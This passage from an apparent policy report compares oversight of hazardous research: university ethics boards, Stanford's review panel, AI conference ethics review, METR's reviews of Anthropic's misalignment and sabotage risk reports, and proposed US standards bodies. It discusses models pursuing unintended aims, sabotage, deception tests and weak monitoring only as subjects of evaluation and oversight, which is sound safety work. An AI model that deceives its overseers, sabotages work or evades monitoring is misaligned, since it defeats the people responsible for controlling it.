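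Boards also struggle with some of the computing research they do see. In interviews for *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), researchers who measure the internet complained that boards were slow and often lacked relevant expertise. One project had needed three submissions. Another interviewee cited a well-known study that tested for censorship by making people's browsers try to load blocked websites. Its review board had considered the usual risks of psychological research, but not what a repressive government might do to someone whose computer had requested a forbidden page. The study used thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021). After long debates, the networking conference SIGCOMM published it in 2015 with a statement at the top about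 the ethical controversy.

### What researchers want from a board

In 2006 the psychologists Patricia Keith-Spiegel, Gerald Koocher and Barbara Tabachnick published a survey of nearly 900 experienced American scientists, who rated 45 characteristics of an ideal ethics board from 1 (not important) to 7 (essential). Workplace studies had found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily after a fair process, and the psychologists expected scientists to respond to ethics boards in the same way. Researchers in several countries have since repeated the survey.

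*Performance of IRBs in China* reproduces the five highest and five lowest American scores. *Perspectives of Singaporean biomedical researchers and research support staff* is a 2020 survey that 71 people completed. It used the same questions and also asked how well respondents' own boards matched the ideal.

| Characteristic of a board | Ideal, US | Ideal, Singapore | Actual, Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
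| Reviews plans promptly | 6.43 | 6.63 | 3.80 |
| Members keep personal biases out of their judgments | 6.17 | 6.54 | 5.13 |
| Protects participants while helping research go ahead | 6.10 | 6.59 | 4.53 |
| Does not suppress sound research to avoid criticism | 6.08 | 6.50 | 5.07 |
| Members know the procedures and the law | 6.01 | 6.49 | 4.81 |
| Offers advice while researchers are writing their plans | 4.30 | 5.74 | 4.00 |
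| Has a diverse membership | 4.07 | 5.74 | 4.74 |
| Teaches researchers about the rules | 4.03 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| Suggests edits to documents | 3.20 | 4.91 | 4.65 |
| Has more than one public member | 2.68 | 4.51 | 4.83 |

Speed ranked first in both Singapore and the United States, and it was also where Singapore's boards fell furthest short. But most of the other high-scoring items concern fairness. Willingness to work with researchers to settle disagreements ranked third in Singapore and tenth in the United States. Treating researchers with respect ranked thirteenth in Singapore, where boards already did fairly well at it.

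Singaporean respondents ranked a board's knowledge of procedures and law eighth in importance, well above its expertise in the subject of the research. Having at least one member who knew the field came 29th, and seeking an outside evaluator when the board lacked expertise came 38th. One likely reason is that an IRB mainly judges consent and safety, often after a funder has judged the science. A committee deciding on information hazards would have to estimate what a stranger could do with a result, so an author would probably care much more whether its members understood the result.

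Having more than one public member ranked last in the United States and Singapore, and among researchers in the Chinese survey. A low score means that researchers see little benefit in public members, not that they would refuse to deal with them. Biologists on both sides of the Cambridge dispute, for example, praised a board made up entirely of residents. But adding public seats will probably win a committee more trust from outsiders than from the scientists it reviews.

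The Singapore survey also found that researchers know little about their boards. Respondents thought it important that members step aside when they have a conflict of interest, with a mean score of 6.18, but 37 of the 73 people who answered the question could not say whether members of their board did so.

Surveys elsewhere suggest that the order is less stable than it looks in the table. In *Exploring Researchers' Perspectives on Institutional Review Boards Functions in Saudi Arabia*, published in 2025, respect for investigators scored highest, absence of bias came a close second, and public members were again last. The survey went to more than 2,000 people, and fewer than 9% (179) answered. The Chinese survey had 757 respondents, but they rated almost everything at about 6, which makes their ranking hard to interpret.

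Board members and researchers can also see the same board differently. *Prioritizing initiatives for institutional review board (IRB) quality improvement* collected 165 responses from board members and staff and 225 from investigators and project coordinators. The boards came closest to the ideal in protecting subjects, respecting investigators and acting on alleged misconduct. They fell furthest short in avoiding duplicate forms, working quickly and fully explaining their decisions. Board members rated their willingness to reverse earlier decisions as nearly ideal, but investigators rated it lower.

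A board's reputation can improve fairly quickly. The University of Oregon's *2025 IRB/RCS Survey Results* (2026) compares researchers' opinions of the same board in 2023 and 2025, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The mean score for "gives a complete rationale" for changes and refusals fell from 3.7 to 2.7, and the score for openness to reversing decisions fell from 4.6 to 3.7. Only 59 people took part in 2025, compared with 144 in 2023, so some of the improvement may be due to dissatisfied researchers not replying.

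### Inconsistent rulings and evasion

Researchers often complain that ethics boards treat similar projects differently. Prunkl and colleagues cite five studies that found boards' decisions varied widely, even though the boards were judging risk to participants, which is fairly well defined. Reviewers of hazardous AI research would probably disagree more, because they would have to predict what strangers might do with the work.

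Koocher describes running into this problem in *How IRBs can improve investigators' opinion* (2006). He had a grant to offer preventive therapy to 120 families who had each lost a child, and his board wanted the consent form to warn parents that the researchers would have to report any child abuse. Koocher thought the warning would hurt grieving parents. He found that the probability that a given family in the study was abusive was below 1 in 1,000, so the chance of at least one abusive family among the 120 was at most 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%. He also asked whether the board had required the same warning in every other study of families. The board dropped the demand.

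Koocher advised boards to publish how long reviews take, what share of plans they decline and which mistakes are most common. He also wanted them to let researchers answer questions during meetings, reconsider disputed rulings, bring in specialists and name their members. One board had refused to identify its members to him until he threatened a freedom-of-information request. The P3CO group was similarly secretive with virologists, though it could at least argue that its work was sensitive.

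Boards that seem unjust may receive less truthful applications. *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006) describes an anonymous survey by Koocher and Keith-Spiegel in which some investigators admitted to deceit. Keith-Spiegel had already been collecting stories of evasion. In one, a researcher who thought her board unresponsive and arrogant gathered most of her data as ordinary class assignments, which did not need its approval. These admissions are rare direct evidence that some researchers withhold work from reviewers they distrust. They do not establish how common deceit is, or whether fairer boards would have prevented it, since people who break rules have a reason to blame the rules.

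### How Stanford's panel works

Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to examine risks to society that IRBs leave out. Its designers wanted every researcher to take part, including those with no interest in ethics, and to reach projects while the plans could still change. They therefore arranged for the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which awards research grants, to hold back the money until the review is complete.

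1. Researchers submit a short statement with their grant proposal. It describes risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then explains how the design of the project will reduce them.
2. HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals and sends the ones it wants to fund to the ESR panel.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, but the researchers do not see the score.
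4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It recommends the others for funding and asks these researchers to reply, for several rounds if necessary.
5. The panel sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI makes the final decision.

The first panels drew professors from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. Stanford publishes the members' names but does not tell researchers who wrote the first comments on their proposal, because the commenters may be colleagues they see every week. The panel's chairs handle later correspondence. The feedback process takes one to two weeks, which should suit the people who rated speed most important.

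At first, researchers would name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the panel changed the form to make them also say what they would do about it. Applicants who can no longer dismiss a risk as improbable have less reason to describe it blandly. They can still leave out a risk altogether, which is harder to fix. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscientists to list the risks of their proposed projects. Most listed minor ones such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. Some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines, as the Stanford panel does for every applicant.

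### The panel's first year

According to Bernstein and colleagues, the panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. All six large projects and ten of the smaller ones had to respond to the panel's comments, and three went through more than one further round. The panel eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

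In their statements on the 35 seed grants, researchers most often discussed unrepresentative data or participants (18 times). Panel members raised at least one new issue in 26 of the projects, most often possible harm to particular groups (11 projects), followed by dual use and failure to involve affected people (8 each). Dual use, the possibility that somebody could turn the work to harmful ends, is the category closest to hazardous AI research.

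The panel responded fairly gently to dual use. One team planned to analyse satellite and similar images for environmental purposes, and recognized that an authoritarian government might use its models for mass surveillance. The team argued that such governments already had the resources to build their own models. Panel members pointed out that the team was assuming a malicious user would find other data more attractive. They suggested some precautions but did not require a reply.

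A team working on sensors that detect stress at work had a harder time satisfying the panel. In its statement, the team acknowledged that employers or governments could use the sensors to spy on people, but said only that it would take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The team explained how it would protect its own data but did not address what would happen after somebody commercialized the sensors. After a further exchange, the researchers promised to explain the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. This commitment does not bind a company that builds its own version.

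### What the researchers thought of it

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and heard back from 23 projects. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and 100% said they would submit to the panel again. Stanford's web page gives 95% confidence intervals of 37 to 77% for the first figure and 87 to 100% for the second. The intervals account for chance in a small group, but not for the possibility that people who disliked the process ignored the survey. If all 12 teams that did not respond would have refused to submit again, the share willing to do so would have been 23 of 35, or 66%.

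The 100% also includes researchers who would submit again only if the funder required it. They made up 37% of those whose proposals had passed without a further round. All those who had gone through further rounds said they would submit again voluntarily. This is weak evidence that closer scrutiny made researchers like the panel more, because very few people had gone through further rounds and all of them had received the money.

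A few applicants had chosen the grant programme because it included the review, so they were probably friendlier to it than AI researchers in general. The panel's designers also wrote the evaluation, though they brought in researchers from outside the panel and the funding programme for the interviews. One author, a dean who supervised some of the participants, took no part in analysing the data.

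The interviews with sixteen grantees are more informative than the percentages. Panel members asked one earth scientist how a project on sea levels would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The scientist replied that sea level does not change more for communities near an ice sheet than for anyone else, and the panel accepted this. The scientist remembered "interacting with real people who understood us". But to one engineer, the last round of letters felt like busywork because the questions were not going to change the research. Several others wanted the panel to say how serious each problem was. The panel rated this with a concern score but did not share it.

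Eleven interviewees thought the panel should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, though five of them wanted it to try repeated discussion first. Engineers tended to be more hesitant. One feared that funding would come to depend on a weighted score of scientific merit and social good, and another thought that research with worrying outcomes might need more study, not less. A medical researcher asked why the panel should have such power if it would not be "taking arrows" when an approved project went wrong. INPO's inspectors share the consequences of an accident with the plants they grade, but a Stanford philosopher who reviews an engineer's sensor loses little if it is misused.

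The panel has limited independence. HAI helps pay for it, chooses which proposals it sees and can overrule it. Researchers who dislike its questions can look for funding elsewhere, which protects academic freedom but also lets them avoid the panel. The panel supported every proposal in its first year, so outsiders could not use its approval to tell which projects were safe. The panel may have made projects safer by changing them, though only four of the sixteen interviewees could name a concrete change.

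### Growth since 2021

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, covering $67 million in research funding, according to a letter to the National Science Foundation from people who run the review (Stanford HAI, 2024). The Stanford Daily reports that the panel has also received requests to look at projects outside the grant process and has begun to expand into other areas of engineering and technology.

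According to the letter, 61% of HAI's projects raised a risk of deliberate misuse, second only to bias at 80%. In the first year, researchers or panel members raised dual use in at most 18 of the 35 seed projects, or 51%. The categories may not match exactly, so the increase could come from how staff classified the comments. It could also reflect the spread of generative AI, which the letter describes as especially concerning.

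In one case from the letter, a team proposed a model to predict whether new chemicals were toxic. While reading the examples on the panel's form, the researchers realized that somebody could use the model to find poisons. They promised to publicize its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged stronger measures because the tool would be so attractive to malicious users. The researchers then consulted government officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for help. In response, the panel began to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

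If the letter is accurate, this is better evidence of trust than the survey, because the researchers disclosed a danger that the panel might have missed and then asked for more review. But it is a single case, and the people who chose it were recommending their method to a federal agency. Nobody outside Stanford appears to have evaluated the panel, and the letter does not include the number of proposals, if any, that the panel has advised HAI not to fund.

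### Ethics review at AI conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, whose organizers can reject a paper regardless of who funded the research. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest, began requiring authors to discuss the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. If a paper was very theoretical, its authors could write that the requirement did not apply.

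Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of this statement, but they could flag it for ethical concerns. The organizers sent flagged papers that had strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the advisers received 13 papers, of which the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. That is a strict outcome, but the advisers saw only papers that a reviewer had already flagged. The process therefore depended on reviewers noticing hazards, just as Breit depended on editors having doubts about a uranium paper.

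NeurIPS adopted ethics guidelines in 2021. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS accepted several papers conditionally that year and rejected one on ethical grounds. The organizers of ICLR, another large conference, screened 190 flagged papers in 2023. Flagging had become common by then, but a flag may concern anything from consent to dangerous software, so these numbers do not measure how many papers were hazardous. By 2025 NeurIPS was also using a checklist to ask authors whether they had considered negative effects and what safeguards they had put on the release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer no if they gave a reason.

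Conference reviewers see only finished work. To get some ethical questions considered earlier, *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) recommends that authors use an IRB where one is available and otherwise ask somebody outside the project to question them. A conference or professional society could also recruit experts for authors to consult. The recommendations leave final responsibility with authors, who know the subject best and may notice problems that a board does not raise.

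Prunkl and colleagues worry that a compulsory statement could make researchers resent the whole subject, or give readers a false sense of security if authors play down the risks. They add that peers cannot judge such statements consistently until the field has agreed on its norms. The SIGCOMM committee faced this problem in 2015. IRBs still disagree with one another, even though they have had decades and a federal regulation to help them settle their norms.

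### Whom AI researchers trust

In 2019 the political scientist Baobao Zhang and her colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents had high trust in scientific and international organizations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries. The survey is dated, but it suggests that a scientific society would be a better host for a review body than a defence ministry.

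A strong majority of respondents also wanted machine learning institutions to review work for potential harms before publication. They said this before NeurIPS first required impact statements and before language models had made some of their employers very rich. They were also endorsing review in general, which is easier to support than a committee's decision to hold back one's own paper.

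## Outside reviewers of AI companies

Much hazardous AI research happens inside a few companies, which pay for it themselves and do not have to submit it to a university panel or a conference. Outsiders learn about it from what the companies publish and from reviewers the companies invite. The company usually decides what these reviewers may see, and it can end the arrangement. Some reviewers have still publicly criticised the companies that invited them.

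### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced models. It has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donations pay for most of its work, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts a significant amount of free use of the companies' models. Barnes, METR's founder and a former OpenAI researcher, has written that it must compete with the companies for staff because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. METR has to raise the money for salaries from donors, unlike INPO, which can match industry salaries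 because the industry pays for them.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. One section covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

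*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to cut any part of the review or veto its publication. METR says that Anthropic cut nothing, and that Anthropic's comments led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

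METR's best guess was that Anthropic had correctly judged the level of risk as of July. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, the reviewers also thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

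The reviewers added that they were not confident their methods would detect a higher risk, which limits how much their agreement shows. Suppose METR would agree with a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk really is low, and 70% of the time when it is not. Its agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4, making it not much stronger evidence than approval by a committee that approves nearly everything. The argument that the model's capabilities are limited is probably sounder, but it weakens as models become more capable.

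### Access and redactions

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports became more critical between 2025 and 2026. In October 2025, Anthropic argued that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts, written answers and staff interviews, and endorsed the conclusion. METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), found the evidence generally clear but disputed how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misalignment were. In May, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research.

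Anthropic gave METR much more access that autumn, on terms that changed from one project to the next.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR had to go on | What Anthropic could do to the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
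| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Redact it or veto publication |
| Study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November | Eleven weeks at the company, about fifteen interviews and internal data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

The September terms come from the note on independence at the start of METR's (2026) summary of the test. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

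The November study used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that comes to about 28 person-weeks, while INPO's teams of twenty spend at least 100 person-weeks on a single nuclear site.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Sceptical readers can examine the first estimate, which comes from an index that combines scores on many tests. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the index had understated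 Anthropic's earlier progress or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which virologists never knew about the P3CO group. But the Health Effects Institute could publish its calculations from confidential records without exposing anybody, while METR could not publish the redacted evidence without revealing the details Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

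METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also said that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This may be the review's most useful disagreement, because Anthropic set that threshold itself.

### Whether published disagreement earns trust

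A reviewer that wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call its report "far from adequate". Anthropic also widened METR's access a few months after METR rejected its reasoning in May, so criticism does not seem to have ended the relationship. Both facts should raise an outsider's trust somewhat, though nobody appears to have measured whether they have.

In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges replied that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A bank cannot remove its supervisor, which is one reason some people want a national testing body. Gyges also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong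 social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

METR deserves credit for its candour about these ties, but candour does not remove them, and any reviewer with enough expertise would probably have some. Working with several companies may help more than cutting friendships would, because a reviewer that several companies let in has less to lose by offending one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in one pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

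METR's disagreements with Anthropic have so far mostly been about the quality of the company's arguments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) headed his discussion of the October review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", and a company can easily accept both of those findings. METR does not appear to have publicly told a company that a model was too dangerous to use. Until it does, nobody can know whether Anthropic would accept such a finding, or whether METR would keep its access afterward.

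### Google's council of 2019

Google's best-known attempt to get outside advice on AI failed before the advisers had given any. On 26 March 2019, Google's president of global affairs announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). MIT Technology Review reported that the council's eight members were to meet four times a year and write reports with feedback on Google's AI projects. The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns, according to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*.

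Two other appointments caused trouble. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that built autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had already protested against Google's work on military drone images. Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, drew far more anger. On 1 April, employees published an open letter asking Google to remove her because of what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views (Fortune, 2019). Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside experts and advocates signed it (Common Dreams, 2019). Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned from the council (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*). Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

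Google's parent company then had about 100,000 employees, so only about one in forty had signed. But those who signed worked at the company whose projects the council would discuss, and Google could hardly present the council as a source of ethical guidance while its own staff campaigned against a member.

Google had picked all eight members. It does not seem to have invited nominations, explained its criteria, or given employees a chance to object before the announcement. A seat for a conservative was defensible, since conservatives also have a stake in how companies use AI. But conservatives had not chosen James to represent them, and the people she had offended had not chosen a member either. If Google had dropped only her, conservatives could have made the same complaint.

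A review body appointed from above can still be credible. The city manager of Cambridge also picked every member of the city's board on recombinant DNA, but he explained his choices to an elected council and gave the board one question to settle. Google's council had no particular decision to make and had issued no rulings, so its critics had little to judge except the list of members.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

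FrontierMath raised a different problem, because many of the mathematicians who built it did not know who was paying them. The research group Epoch AI announced this benchmark, a fixed set of hard, unpublished math problems for testing AI models, in November 2024. Earlier models had solved about 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

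An Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and had been told not to discuss the problems by email, so most assumed that only Epoch would see the answers. According to The Decoder, more than 60 mathematicians were not told of OpenAI's involvement. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six major contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. Most of the six were unsure they would have taken part if they had known.

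Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of the group's agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was preparing and would withhold. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, and got it shortly before the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure (Fortune, 2025), but by Epoch's own account, the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

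Besiroglu also pointed to the 50 reserved problems as a way to verify results independently. But bruce, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited Epoch's lead mathematician in noting that those problems did not exist yet. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the test problems. No evidence has emerged that it broke the promise, but a company can gain from seeing a test even without training on it, for instance by choosing the version of a model that scores best.

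The reserved set is a real safeguard, but it can reliably detect only a fairly large advantage from access. If a model has a true success rate of 25%, its score on the 50 reserved problems will have a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 6 percentage points. The standard error is about 3 points on the other 250 problems and about 7 points for the difference between the two scores, so the gap would have to reach roughly 13 points before it clearly exceeded chance. A model that scored 25% on the problems OpenAI had seen and 18% on the rest would not look suspicious, even if access had helped it.

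Epoch gave better evidence of its independence in April 2025, when it published a result unfavorable to OpenAI, its funder. It tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own figure. The gap had innocent explanations, since OpenAI's figure came from an earlier version of the model that used more computing power, and from a different selection of problems.

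Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to announce both publicly. When it added a harder tier of problems later that year, it disclosed OpenAI's role and again withheld some of the solutions from the company. Epoch's page for prospective funders now lists full editorial independence among its considerations before accepting a partnership. The Health Effects Institute keeps its sponsors out of its studies, whereas OpenAI was paying for problems that would soon be used to test its own models.

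### Conflicts of interest on the UN panel

Disclosure is also a main safeguard on the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its forty members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the opposition of the United States. They summarise research for governments and do not approve or forbid anything.

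The limit of two keeps any one company from filling the panel with its staff. It doesn't cover professors who receive a company's grants, advise it or own its shares, and they could easily outnumber its employees. Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the panel of many of the people who know the newest models best. HEI solved a similar problem by looking abroad for its analysts, but a panel that already draws on the whole world can't do that.

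Members with ties to a company could explain how its models work while other members write the passages that assess those models. Outsiders would trust this arrangement only if they could see who had stepped aside and from which passages.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which rules on posts that Facebook and Instagram have removed or left up, is better protected from the company that founded it than METR is from Anthropic. Facebook, now Meta, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board, so it cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. Facebook chose the first four co-chairs, then chose the other founding members with them. Trustees can remove a member for misconduct but not for a decision. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's broader recommendations but must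 respond to them publicly within sixty days.

An AI company could copy most of the Oversight Board's design. If it put the money for reviews in a trust, its reviewers wouldn't have to wonder whether their next invitation depends on their last report. A deadline for public answers would have required Anthropic to respond to each of METR's criticisms. Users can also appeal to the Oversight Board, so Meta does not select every case, and an AI company could give its researchers and customers a similar right.

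However, the board has depended on Meta for information. In 2021 it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump and asked about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. Facebook told the board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions. That September the board learned from *The Wall Street Journal* that the programme covered millions of users, and it complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming.

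Critics also object that a board created by a company reviews only what the company lets it. Meta let its board judge individual posts but not the algorithms that decide how many people see them. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and three months later the board criticised it for acting hastily. An AI company could set up a similar, well-funded board with binding power over complaints about a chatbot's answers, while keeping full control of training and internal use, where most of its hazardous research takes place.

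## The proposed US standards body for frontier AI

METR can examine Anthropic's models only because Anthropic lets it. In 2026 several people proposed a permanent American system for examining frontier models, the most capable ones, that would not depend on developers' permission. The examiners would test what a model can do and check how its developer controls it, but they would not review research papers or approve experiments.

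### Hassabis's plan

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the best-known plan on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants the United States to create a standards body under federal oversight, paid for mostly by industry because skilled testers and large computers are expensive. It would work like this:

1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "frontier-class", and updates them as models improve.
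2. Companies whose models reach those scores voluntarily share them for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories, tests for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. At first it would consult the companies when writing its tests. Later it would write its own secret tests so that nobody could tune a model to them, as some worried OpenAI could do with its access to FrontierMath.

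The plan is vaguest about independence. Hassabis wants a board that "includes" independent technical experts and people from open-source development, but he doesn't say whether they would hold a majority or who would choose them. Companies would hand over models "up to 30 days" before release, which sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company could hand one over a week before release and still comply.

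### How FINRA works

Hassabis models the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American brokerage firms under SEC supervision. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades for the public to join. More than 3,000 firms fund FINRA through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading.

Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with seats reserved for small firms. The board appoints all other governors, including the public governors, who must outnumber the industry governors. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by the former officials and policy researchers Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), reports a continuing concern about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest. Outsiders would find this hard to correct because the board picks its own public members.

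FINRA can fine, suspend or bar a broker, and it can expel a firm. The accused can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably cannot hold that much power without government supervision. A private AI body that could keep a model off the American market would be open to the same legal challenge. The compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan may therefore legally require federal oversight.

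FINRA's record is mixed. Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm belonged to FINRA or its predecessor for decades while he stole billions of dollars through an investment advisory business that FINRA had little authority to inspect. A committee of FINRA's governors concluded in 2009 that FINRA's examiners had still come across facts they should have pursued. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru later found that 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those were back in the industry within a year. But the economists could do this study because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, whereas nobody could do the same with INPO's grades.

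The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), also by Nguyen, attributes FINRA's legitimacy to its thousands of members and its independent board. Because thousands of members fund FINRA, it depends little on any one broker. If three AI companies split the cost of a standards body equally, any of them could cripple it by leaving and withdrawing a third of its funding.

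### What went wrong with credit ratings

Industry also funds credit rating agencies such as Moody's, with much worse results. These agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the early 1970s bond issuers have mostly paid. Before the 2008 crisis, banks turned risky home loans into securities and hired agencies to rate them. A government inquiry later found that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top grade in 2006.

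A broker who finds FINRA too strict can't switch to a more lenient equivalent, but a bank that disliked one rating agency's opinion could take its business to another. Suppose that any one examiner would fail a dangerous product 80% of the time. A seller who has to accept the first examiner's decision gets the product through 20% of the time. If the seller can approach three examiners whose judgments are independent, the chance that at least one will pass it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, even if all three are honest. Repeat business makes the problem worse, because an examiner who is often strict will lose clients to one who isn't.

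### Verifiers that developers hire

The main plan in Congress would give AI companies this kind of choice. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put out a draft AI law for discussion. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. Under the bill, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes it, a developer's duties would grow with its size:

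| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
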